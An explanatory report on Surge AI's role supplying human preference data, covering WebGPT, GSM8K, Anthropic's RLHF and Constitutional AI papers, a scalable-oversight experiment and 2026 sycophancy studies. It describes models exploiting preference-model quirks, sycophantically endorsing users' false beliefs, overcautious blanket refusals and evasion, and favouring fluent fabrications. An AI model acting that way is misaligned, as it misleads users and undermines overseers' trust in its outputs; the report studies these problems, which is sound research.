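# Surge AI as a supplier of human preference data to AI labs

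## How preference data works, and Surge AI's first work for OpenAI (2020 to 2021)

Surge AI is an American company that sells human judgments to AI developers. Its contractors write examples for AI systems to imitate, choose the better of two AI answers, or check whether an answer is correct. Edwin Chen, who previously worked on machine learning at Google, Facebook and Twitter, founded the company in 2020 and still runs it. The contractors work largely through DataAnnotation, a platform that Futurism, following the business magazine Inc., describes as a Surge subsidiary. Surge's revenue exceeded $1 billion in 2024, according to the trade site AI Engineer. The earliest detailed accounts of its work for an AI lab are in two research papers that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published in late 2021.

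In *Surge*, a blog post that introduced the company, Chen (2020) wrote that it grew out of a decade of trouble with labels, the tags such as "spam" or "hate speech" that people attach to data so that software can learn from them. Outside suppliers would take three months to label 10,000 rows of text, and half of the labels would be junk. Chen offered "MTurk 2.0", a more selective successor to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The pandemic had put many educated people out of work or kept them at home, and Chen saw them as a potential workforce. The jobs on offer in 2020 ranged from content moderation and image recognition to phone calls that gathered business information, but did not yet include judging a language model's answers. Customers could use the labelling software with their own staff or pay for Surge's workforce, for which Surge AI has recommended 30 to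 40 cents a minute, or $18 to $24 an hour.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model such as GPT-3, OpenAI's main system at the time, learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. This makes it fluent but not particularly likely to answer a question well. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer that a computer could apply, but people can compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons. Contractors choose between answers, and their recorded choices are called preference data. A separate model, called the preference model or reward model, learns from this data to score new answers as the contractors would. Developers then train the original model to produce answers that score highly.

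Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe each stage in detail in *WebGPT*. They wanted GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions by searching the web, and took most of the questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model used a text-only browser. At each turn it received a written summary of the current page and produced a command, such as to run a search, follow a link or quote a passage. The quoted passages became the references for its final answer.

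GPT-3 could not operate this browser without examples of valid commands, so contractors used the same browser to answer questions while the software recorded their actions. The team collected 6,209 of these demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. However, even a perfect imitation would only match the contractors' performance.

The comparisons served to lift that ceiling. A contractor saw two answers to the same question, each with its references. In the full procedure, the contractor rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well they supported each claim, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". For most of the project, contractors could skip the intermediate ratings in nine out of ten comparisons. A comparison still took about ten minutes, and the team collected 21,548 of them.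 Training used only the final verdict and merged "much better" with "better", which reduced each comparison to A, B or a tie.

About 16,000 comparisons went into training the preference model, and the team kept the rest for evaluation. The preference model takes a question and an answer with references, and returns a single number. The number means nothing alone; only gaps between scores matter. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, the predicted probability that a contractor prefers A is

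P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the contractor chooses A is 50%. If A scores 1 higher, e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance is 1/1.37, or about 73%. If A scores 2 higher, it is 88%. In training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the preference model gave to the contractor's actual choice. When A scores 1 higher, the penalty is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, which moves scores apart where contractors consistently favour one kind of answer and keeps them close where contractors split. A tie counts as half a vote for each answer.

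Nakano and colleagues then optimised the browsing model against these scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, receives the preference model's score as its reward, and is adjusted to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that imitates contractors. The other method, "best-of-n", needs no further training. The imitating model writes several answers, for example 64, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Contractors preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the plain imitating model 68% of the time, against 58% for reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little, so the final WebGPT models did not use reinforcement learning. They are RLHF only in a loose sense, although the preference model scores answers in both methods.

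Contractors also supplied the evaluation data, the judgments used to measure a finished model. They preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. Copying alone would be expected to yield 50%, so the result is some evidence that comparisons contain information that demonstrations lack, although Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that a model might also beat its demonstrators by being less erratic. New contractors preferred the model's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For that test, the team removed the references and gave much shorter instructions, because they worried that the detailed criteria might not match what ordinary readers want.

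Collecting this data was expensive. At the average times above, the demonstrations and comparisons took roughly 5,100 hours of work, and adding more data brought modest gains. Doubling the demonstrations raised the model's score by about 0.13 points, which, by the formula, means it would be preferred 53% of the time to the model trained on half as many. Doubling the comparisons made the preference model about 1.8% more accurate. These returns help explain why a lab would want a supplier that could find many capable people.

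### Whose preferences, and how firm

OpenAI first used freelancers from Upwork, then brought in Surge AI to collect more data. Ten Upwork contractors provided about a quarter of the data, and 46 Surge contractors provided about three quarters. Five people provided about half of the data. Most of the contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. They were paid by the hour and first completed a paid trial, in which the researchers checked their work by hand. Nakano and colleagues thank Surge AI in their acknowledgements, in particular Edwin Chen, Andrew Mauboussin, Craig Pettit and Bradley Webb. They also name ten contractors from Upwork and 25 from Surge.

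To measure how consistent the judgments were, the researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every contractor. Contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement. Coin-flipping would produce 50%. (The 73% in the worked example matches only by coincidence, since it was the predicted share of people who prefer one answer.) So two well-educated people with the same instructions disagreed roughly one time in four. Carelessness is probably not the whole explanation, since the researchers who had written the instructions agreed with contractors hardly more often than contractors agreed among themselves. People differ over whether an irrelevant paragraph is worse than a missing detail, and there is no correct answer to check against.

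OpenAI had also narrowed the question it asked contractors. They judged whether a claim was supported by a reliable reference or common knowledge, rather than whether it was true, which would have taken expertise and independent research. This made the task feasible and the judgments more consistent. But a preference model can at best reflect what its contractors were able to notice. Nakano and colleagues point out that the procedure rewards a model for choosing references that contractors will find convincing, even where those references misrepresent the evidence. They expected this problem to grow with more capable models and harder questions.

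### Answers with a key

Two months before WebGPT, OpenAI published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 school maths problems with written solutions. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Upwork freelancers wrote the first thousand, and Surge AI then scaled up the collection.

Surge AI later published OpenAI's instructions to the writers. Every answer had to be a single whole number, which lets a person or a program check immediately whether two solutions agree. Surge favoured people with degrees in mathematics or science, and another contractor reviewed each newcomer's first five problems before the newcomer could join the team. OpenAI supplied starter problems generated by GPT-3, but many of them made no sense, and most contractors found it easier to start from scratch.

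Once the set was complete, contractors re-solved every problem, but never one they had written themselves. The team repaired or threw out any problem on which the answers differed. Many of the faults at this stage were ambiguities, which are hard for a problem's writer to see. In one problem, a man who feels cold adds half of the 14 blankets in his closet to his bed, and the question is how much his blankets warm him. Some readers count seven blankets, while others assume that one was already on the bed and count eight. After the repairs, the team ran another check on a smaller subset, and contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. Cobbe and colleagues use this figure as their estimate of how many problems contain a serious error or ambiguity, but say that subtler errors may be more common.

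That 1.7% is not quite comparable with the 27% disagreement in WebGPT, because the maths figure comes after a round of repairs and the WebGPT figure measures raw judgments. Preference data can't be repaired in the same way. When two contractors disagree about a maths problem, someone can work out who made the mistake, or find the ambiguous phrase and rewrite it. Researchers can respond to a disagreement about which of two essays on swear words is more useful by clarifying the instructions or recording a tie, but neither reveals a correct answer.

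A checkable answer also yields much more training data. Cobbe and colleagues had GPT-3 generate 100 solutions to each of some 7,500 training problems and marked each solution right or wrong by its final number. This produced about 750,000 marked solutions with no further human judgment, whereas each new comparison in WebGPT took a person another ten minutes. They used the marks to train a "verifier", a model that estimates whether a solution is correct. At test time, they generated 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier rated highest. With this help, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) slightly outperformed a conventionally trained one with 175 billion.

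When solutions are marked only by their final number, one that reaches the right number by bad reasoning still counts as correct. Accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more candidate solutions, up to about 400, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to bad solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly. A preference model can fail in the same way. In mathematics, checking against the answer key reveals the failure immediately, but with preferences the only remedy is to ask more people.

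Many in the field believe that GSM8K problems have leaked into models' training data, according to *Math*, a page by Scale AI, Surge's best-known rival. According to *GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K)*, a glossary entry by the software vendor Klu, researchers found label errors in the dataset in February 2025 and released a corrected version.

### Four grades of evidence

Accounts of who made GSM8K differ slightly, which makes it a useful case for sorting claims about Surge AI by reliability.

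A paper's text is the best evidence of who did what, because the people who ran the data collection wrote it. Cobbe and colleagues credit Upwork freelancers with the first thousand GSM8K problems and Surge with the expansion. A customer's statement, such as a thank-you in an announcement, is good evidence that a relationship existed but a poor guide to its extent. When OpenAI announced GSM8K, it thanked the team at Surge "for performing the GSM8K data collection" and did not mention Upwork. The supplier's own claim needs the most caution. Surge AI writes that it created all 8,500 problems, and this simpler account has spread to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, which lists Surge as the only annotator.

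According to TBPN Digest (2025), a second-hand summary, OpenAI hired Surge within months of Surge's founding to help models detect harmful responses. Neither of the two OpenAI papers mentions such work. Surge AI's *Stellar Data*, a sales page on the company's site, lists an OpenAI project on improving a language model's behaviour with a curated dataset. This may well be the same job, but neither source is confirmation from OpenAI, and both accounts could have come from Surge.

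## Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset and who labelled it (April 2022)

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a general-purpose assistant on roughly 160,000 human comparisons. The researchers found their contractors through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork, not Surge AI, and write that they used both platforms throughout the project. The acknowledgements thank individual people but no data company. The appendix on data collection covers hiring, pay, instructions and demographics but does not mention Surge.

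The mistake of crediting Surge with the labelling probably starts with its marketing. In an undated case study on Anthropic, Surge AI calls the April 2022 research one of the most important advances in the field, then turns to its own service. Another version of the text, Surge AI's *Large Language Models*, which mentions Claude 3, also sets the paper beside the service. Anyone skimming either page will connect the two. But according to the case study, Anthropic came to Surge only after struggling to gather good feedback and finding several other platforms lacking, which suggests that Surge was not involved in the earlier research. As with GSM8K, the paper's text is better evidence. It doesn't mention Surge, and although that can't strictly rule out a small uncredited role, Bai and colleagues describe their workforce in enough detail to make one unlikely.

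Anthropic's researchers began with American workers who held Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, about 20 of whom produced some 80% of the early data. The researchers read the workers' conversations and kept those who wrote well and varied their topics, expecting good writers to be good judges too. They did not select workers for label quality. After adding people from Upwork, they had a core group of about 30, roughly half from each platform. The Mechanical Turk half, paid by the task, worked faster and usually supplied 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons. A wider pool of Mechanical Turk workers mostly tried to provoke harmful answers. Anthropic's own staff built the interface, vetted the contractors and answered their questions daily on Slack, tasks that make up much of what Surge sells.

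### Two answers at every turn

A contractor wrote a message to the model, saw two answers and picked one. The conversation continued from the chosen answer, and a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, contractors asked for advice or for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the other task, known as red-teaming, they tried to draw out harmful answers, such as help planning a robbery, and picked the more harmful one.

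Bai and colleagues largely let the contractors judge by intuition what counted as "helpful" or "harmful". They wanted to test whether the training method worked rather than settle what an assistant should do. They also hoped a large, varied dataset would work as well as a smaller one with stricter checks. Contractors could mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but the team used this only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

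The data came in three batches, as the models that wrote the answers improved:

| Batch | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early assistant, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The highest-scoring of several answers, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

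The total of 162,000 comparisons is about seven and a half times the number in WebGPT. Anthropic released the helpfulness data with the paper and promised to release the rest later. Bai and colleagues argued that companies should share data of this kind because they saw no way it could cause the harm that a released model might.

Asking contractors to choose the more harmful answer turned out to be a mistake. It let them explore how badly the model could behave, but each choice made the conversation more harmful, so the data contained almost no examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. More careful contractors would not have fixed this, because the problem was the instruction. Models could score well by flatly refusing, and at one stage many of them responded to any expression of displeasure by recommending therapy. The team partly corrected this by training on a larger share of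 helpfulness prompts, and advised others to have contractors choose the better answer in both tasks.

### How good the judgments were

Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the contractors about 63% of the time. The equivalent figure for WebGPT was 74%, although that project counted ties differently and gave its contractors much more detailed criteria. Bai and colleagues called their figure poor, but suspected that the sample was harder than average because their preference model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

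The usual way to screen out poor labellers is to give everyone the same items with known answers and drop the people who score badly, but this was hard to do with open-ended conversations. When the team had contractors review one another's work, those who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so the check would have discouraged the conversations the researchers wanted. Better models also made the task harder. The final preference model predicted the contractors' choice 74% of the time on the base data, 70% on the rejection-sampling data and 67% on the online data.

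Low agreement matters less if contractors err at random, because their errors largely cancel over tens of thousands of comparisons and a preference model can still learn the underlying tendency. The largest preference model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the contractors did, which is some sign that this happened. Contractors also preferred the finished assistant's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers thought many of the writers' prompts were too easy.

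Averaging the judgments of many contractors does not remove a bias that most of them share. Bai and colleagues had told contractors that "lying isn't helpful". In longer instructions, they warned that the model often invented websites and statistics, and told contractors to treat any link with great suspicion. Contractors still often preferred answers with dead links, though clicking a link takes only a few seconds. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking. Contractors probably preferred answers with harder-to-check errors even more often.

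The preference models had a similar weakness. On an earlier Anthropic test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, they picked the better answer 86% of the time, but in three cases they picked, with high confidence, a polished, misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the question was how American presidential elections work. The good answer was an apology for not knowing, and the bad one was a fluent explanation, supposedly from a government website, that a candidate needs at least 250 of 270 electors. (The real numbers are 270 and 538.) This is weaker evidence about contractors than the dead links are, because Anthropic researchers wrote the bad answer by hand and the preference models had trained only on text written by models. Quite a few people might also prefer a mostly correct explanation to none.

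In another example, the assistant gave a plausible history of the word "gaol" with slightly wrong Old French and Medieval Latin forms, which few readers would catch without a reference book. Bai and colleagues concluded from such cases that once errors are too subtle for contractors to notice, training no longer penalises them. They therefore doubted that human feedback was the best way to make models honest. It did help somewhat, as RLHF raised the larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

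### How a small lean can grow

An error that contractors slightly prefer is worse than one that merely goes unpenalised, because training can make it much more common. RLHF usually maximises the preference model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model, which is the model before this training. The score of an answer y is r(y), the base model gives that answer with probability π₀(y), and the trained model gives it with probability π(y). The penalty is b times the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), so a larger b penalises drift more heavily.

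At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. That requires r(y) − b·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/b)

For any two answers, training therefore multiplies the odds between them by e^(d/b), where d is the gap between their scores.

Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief, the model can either go along with it or correct it, and contractors choose the pleasing wrong answer 55% of the time. By the preference formula, the wrong answer scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the base model gives each answer half the time and b is 0.1, the odds of the wrong answer become e^2, about 7.4 to 1, and the trained model gives it about 88% of the time. If b is 1, the trained model gives it 55% of the time, the same rate at which contractors chose it. A weaker penalty magnifies the contractors' preference,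 and it would magnify a 55% preference for the truth just as much.

The effect of training also depends on the base model, and is much smaller if the model already answers correctly almost every time. If it gave the wrong answer only 1% of the time, the same training would raise this to about 7%.

Real training stops well short of this optimum. Bai and colleagues set b to 0.001, at which the formula would make the wrong answer almost certain. They thought such a small penalty probably had little effect and might be unnecessary. So the amount of training limited the drift more than the penalty did.

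Anthropic also tested for over-optimisation by splitting its comparisons in half, training a preference model on each half, and training an assistant against one of the two. Both preference models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave increasingly inflated scores because the assistant had begun to exploit its quirks. But the same contractors supplied both halves, so both preference models would learn any bias the contractors shared, and the test could not reveal it.

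### Two tests from 2026

The pleasing wrong answer in the example is a case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Two papers from 2026 reach rather different conclusions about how much sycophancy preference data causes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the formula above and prove when training will make a model more sycophantic. If optimisation is weak, the condition is that agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. A majority of contractors favouring agreement does not guarantee this, because a few agreeing answers that lose very badly can lower the average.

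To see how often the condition holds, they took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and suggests that it does. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Three public preference models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

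Agreement scored higher on many prompts, but correction scored higher on most. Where agreement scored higher, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set led to more sycophantic answers. The effect was reversed where correction scored higher. A model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it. The main weakness is that the agreeing and correcting answers may differ in tone as well as content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measured preference could be for encouraging prose.

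Shapira and colleagues also suggest that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. Anthropic's contractors in 2022 judged replies to their own messages, whereas most of the WebGPT questions came from strangers on Reddit. If the conjecture is right, Anthropic's set-up carried the greater risk of sycophancy, but Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture.

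As a remedy, they propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief, just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the two-answer example, subtracting 0.20 would cancel the gap. The remedy depends on software that can reliably detect agreement, including tacit agreement, and they have not tested the remedy in training.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked at actual training runs instead. They measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models whose developers had published a copy from every stage. They focused mainly on the step from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, to training on preference data. The study used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a medical question or a GSM8K maths question when the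 user pushes back. The Perez benchmark measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinions, and ELEPHANT measures excessive validation and evasiveness in personal advice. The table gives the sycophancy scores before and after preference training, in per cent.

| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Perez | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
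| ELEPHANT | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, fell in another four and stayed level in one. The average change across all nine was about a quarter of a point. Before the preference stage, every model already had at least 92% of its score afterwards. The biggest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the Perez benchmark, came from a final round of training that used tasks with automatically checkable answers and no preference data.

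Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training data evoked it. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers evoked it more than the rejected ones, so the bias toward sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues describe seems to appear here too. But fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference stage, and for every model the four datasets that evoked the pattern most strongly were fine-tuning datasets.

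The two sets of results are compatible. Shapira and colleagues show what optimisation does on prompts where agreement scores higher, while Yang and colleagues measure the net effect over many prompts. If agreement scores higher on a third of prompts and correction scores higher on the rest, much of the effect may cancel out. Some models also had little room to get worse, since SmolLM3 already sided with the user 91.8% of the time. Based on these open models, preference data contributes to sycophancy but is probably not its main source.

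It is harder to say whether this result rules out human preferences themselves as a cause of sycophancy. The models in the second paper are small, and other companies' leading models generated much of their fine-tuning data. Those leading models had also been through preference training and could have passed on sycophancy from it, a possibility that Yang and colleagues could not rule out. The result also does not carry over easily to Anthropic's 2022 assistant. Bai and colleagues started from a model that had learned to behave as if it had been given a long prompt full of example conversations, and nearly all of its later training came from the contractors' choices. They did not fine-tune it on example answers written by people or other assistants.

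## Surge AI in the papers of Anthropic and Google (late 2022)

The April 2022 assistant learned both helpfulness and harmlessness from contractors' choices. In December, Anthropic published a method that kept the human labels for helpfulness and dropped the ones for harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a language model compare answers for harm instead, using 16 written principles that they called a constitution. (Yuntao Bai is the first author of both papers.)

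The method still relied on a great deal of human data. Its preference model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 machine-made comparisons for harmlessness. Contractors wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a model wrote the other 140,335. The method also started from an assistant already trained with RLHF on human helpfulness data.

### How a model replaced the harm labels

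In the first stage, the helpful assistant corrects its own answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. The software then prompts it to identify what is harmful in its answer, then rewrite the answer without the harm. The new version advises against hacking because hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. The software repeats the critique and rewrite four times for each prompt, drawing a random principle each time. The critiques were often inaccurate, but the first rewrite still removed most of the harm in nearly every case. The researchers trained a fresh model to imitate the rewrites, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

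The second stage is RLHF, except that a model replaces people in comparing answers for harmlessness. The newly trained model writes two answers to a provoking prompt, and another model, called the feedback model, picks the better one under one of the principles. One principle favors the less harmful answer, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. These choices are combined with the human helpfulness comparisons to train a single preference model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as before.

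A contractor's choice usually counts as a full win for one answer. The feedback model instead gives a probability for each answer, which the preference model learns to match. Under the preference formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, whereas training on a full win always widens the gap. Bai and colleagues got much better results with probabilities than with full wins. But when the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were always close to 0 or 100%, and the assistant trained on them gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited every probability to between 40 and 60%, which capped the target score gap for any comparison at 0.41.

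The main practical advantage of principles is that they are easy to change. In the April dataset, the instruction to pick the more harmful answer had shaped tens of thousands of choices, and undoing it would have meant collecting new ones. With a constitution, the researchers can rewrite a sentence and run the feedback model again. They did this when the assistant became preachy, adding language against accusatory answers. Principles are also easier to inspect, since nobody can read through 100,000 choices and summarize them. But the researchers chose these principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and they say that a wider group of people should choose them again.

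Training can over-optimise for a model's judgments too. With too much training, the assistant began to answer most of the provocative prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues also worry that reducing the need for human feedback lets developers release models that few people have observed closely.

### Surge contractors as the judges

According to the paper, Surge contractors ran the tests that compared the finished models, while the human preference data came from the earlier period when Anthropic worked mainly with Upwork and Mechanical Turk. The tests worked like the April data collection, except that the two answers at each turn came from different models. The team collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. The acknowledgements thank Surge, Mechanical Turk and Upwork together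 for "most of the data", which readers could easily take to mean that Surge supplied training data.

The team converted the contractors' choices into Elo scores, a rating scale from chess. If one model scores g points higher than another, contractors should prefer it with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)). This is the preference formula in different units, where one point of preference-model score equals 174 Elo points.

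Surge's contractors rated the constitutional assistant clearly more harmless than the one trained on human harm labels. But their instructions differed from those in earlier tests, which had asked only for the more harmless answer. When two answers were similarly harmless, the contractors were now told to choose the one that engaged with the question and explained its objections rather than the evasive one.

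Suppose two assistants are equally harmless, but one explains its refusals and the other always replies "I can't answer that". Contractors who judge only harm would split evenly, so the gap would be zero. If the new instruction led them to pick the explanation 75% of the time, the chart would show a gap in harmlessness of 400 × log₁₀(0.75/0.25), or 191 points, even though the assistants do equal harm.

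The assistant trained with the older method, on human harm labels, scored worse for harmlessness in the later stages of its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive. Its labels came from the earlier period, when contractors probably rewarded evasion, so it seems to have lost points for behavior it had learned from them.

The researchers also trained a model to predict how contractors would rate the harm in a conversation from 0 to 4, and used it to score answers to 64 hand-picked prompts. Both the older assistant and the constitutional one became steadily less harmful during training by this measure. The measure is rough, because contractors may use the five-point scale differently, but it too suggests that the falling Elo score had little to do with harm.

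The new instruction is defensible, because an assistant that refuses everything is harmless but useless, and the researchers had set out to fix evasiveness. The same contractors also judged all the models under the same rules. But the main result depends on human judgments that combined harm with manner, and Anthropic decided how to combine them. The evidence that the method worked also rested on about 8,000 human labels for harm, although training used none.

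### Supervising a model that knows more

A month before the Constitutional AI paper, Anthropic and Surge studied the related problem of scalable oversight, or how people can check the work of a model that knows more than they do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) has three co-authors from Surge, Edwin Chen, Craig Pettit and Scott Heiner, who recruited and managed the participants. Anthropic left qualification, training and payment to Surge, which paid at least $20 an hour for active work.

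The experiment follows the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "sandwiching" proposal. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end. The ordinary people are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model that surpassed all human experts, except that experts can still tell them whether they succeeded.

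Bowman and colleagues used a simplified version, in which multiple-choice tests with known answers replaced the experts. MMLU has exam questions in subjects from law to sociology, and many of the questions need specialist knowledge. QuALITY has questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit kept participants from reading a story in full. Participants could question a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic chat assistant however they liked before choosing an answer and stating their confidence.

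Surge supplied ten participants, five for each test. At least three of their names also appear among the Surge contractors whom Nakano and colleagues thank in the WebGPT paper, which suggests that the same small pool of skilled people was serving competing labs.

The researchers excluded one participant from each test for scoring too high without help. One scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, far above the other participants and above the model's best result. Keeping them would have contradicted the premise that the model could provide something participants lacked. The table gives the accuracy of the remaining eight participants.

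| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four participants' combined answer, with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants using the model did much better than either they or the model did alone. They beat even the best model-only method, in which the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a preference model picked the best attempt before the model gave its answer.

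The participants' notes help explain the gain. On MMLU, they learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question and cleared the assistant's memory between questions so that an earlier mistake could not affect later answers. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and checked them against the story. They also found that the assistant readily accepted corrections, which helped when they were right. But it sometimes went along with their misunderstandings, another example of sycophancy, even though they were relying on its knowledge.

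The results for confidence are less encouraging. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the group's combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. On QuALITY, 89 answers reached that confidence, and 88% of them were right. At 99% confidence, each test should have produced about one error, but there were about 16 on MMLU and 11 on QuALITY.

Part of the cause may be that the researchers combined the answers by multiplying the probabilities that the four participants gave to each option. If four people choose the same option with 60% confidence each and spread the rest evenly over the other three, multiplying and rescaling to a total of 100% gives their choice about 99%. This method is reasonable if the four make mistakes independently, but all four had questioned the same assistant, which could have misled them in the same way. Bowman and colleagues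 report that participants sometimes accepted false claims because they sounded plausible. A lab that used the group's most confident answers as training labels could not tell the 16 wrong ones from the 68 right ones.

The experiment is decent evidence that people can get more out of an unreliable model than it gives by default, and that researchers can study the problem with existing models and tests. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could supervise a superhuman system. Participants learned the correct answer after every question, so they could see which strategies worked, and in the situation that worries researchers, nobody can supply that feedback. Even with it, participants' accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves. Excluding the two strongest participants also made it harder to see cases where the assistant failed to help. The assistant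 was unreliable, but nobody had trained it to deceive the participants, which would be a much harder test.

Labs don't seem to have taken such methods much further in practice. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a frontier lab using these oversight protocols in production. A lab could be doing so without publishing it. Whether Constitutional AI counts depends partly on the definition. Its inventors present it as a way to scale supervision, but it replaces the human judge with a model, whereas Bowman's participants used a model to improve their own judgments.

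Bodkin and colleagues think that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bowman's participants needed about 11 turns of conversation to answer one multiple-choice question on MMLU, and people probably won't give that much attention to every change in a codebase.

### Google, and what customers say

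Surge AI's customer list includes a 2022 Google paper, *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, about training models to follow written instructions. Surge counts it among the advances that its datasets "powered", but does not say on the list what its contractors did. The list also includes Constitutional AI, where Surge's documented role was testing the models. It is therefore unclear from the list whether Google bought training data, evaluation data or something smaller.

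Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote both papers above, calls Surge "an excellent partner to us in supporting our technical AI alignment research" in Surge AI's case study. Two of his co-authors on the oversight paper also praise the company on its sales page. Ethan Perez compares collecting human data through Surge to launching a job on a computing cluster, and Samuel Bowman recommends it to researchers who don't want to manage annotators themselves.

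Surge selected these three statements, and none of them includes a measurement of quality. Perez and Bowman mostly praise Surge's convenience, which had some value for Anthropic because its own staff had managed the contractors for the April dataset.

Surge AI claims more in the case study than the two papers document. It says its contractors provide human feedback for Anthropic's RLHF and attack Anthropic's safety defences to find gaps. Surge AI also advertises data that is twice as accurate at half the cost, citing an unnamed start-up's comparison with the five biggest vendors. It does not say what the start-up measured or how.

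### Independent evidence on quality and price

Two academic papers from the same period allow a partial check. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) proposed ABC-Eval as a better way to evaluate chatbots. People mark whether each chatbot reply shows a specific behaviour, such as contradicting itself or ignoring the user. Finch et al. tried university students, Mechanical Turk workers and Surge contractors as evaluators. Everyone had to pass a short training course for each of eight tasks. Each group was then to evaluate five conversations in full.

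After two weeks, only the Surge group had finished. Too few students took part, and too few of the Mechanical Turk workers passed the training. However, the researchers paid Surge contractors about $20 an hour and the other two groups about $10, and they acknowledge that pay might explain the difference. A Surge employee had also chosen the 125 contractors for their strong performance on past projects. The trial shows that Surge could quickly provide people who passed the training and did the work, but not that they would outperform equally well-paid and carefully selected people from elsewhere. It also did not compare the accuracy of the groups' finished work.

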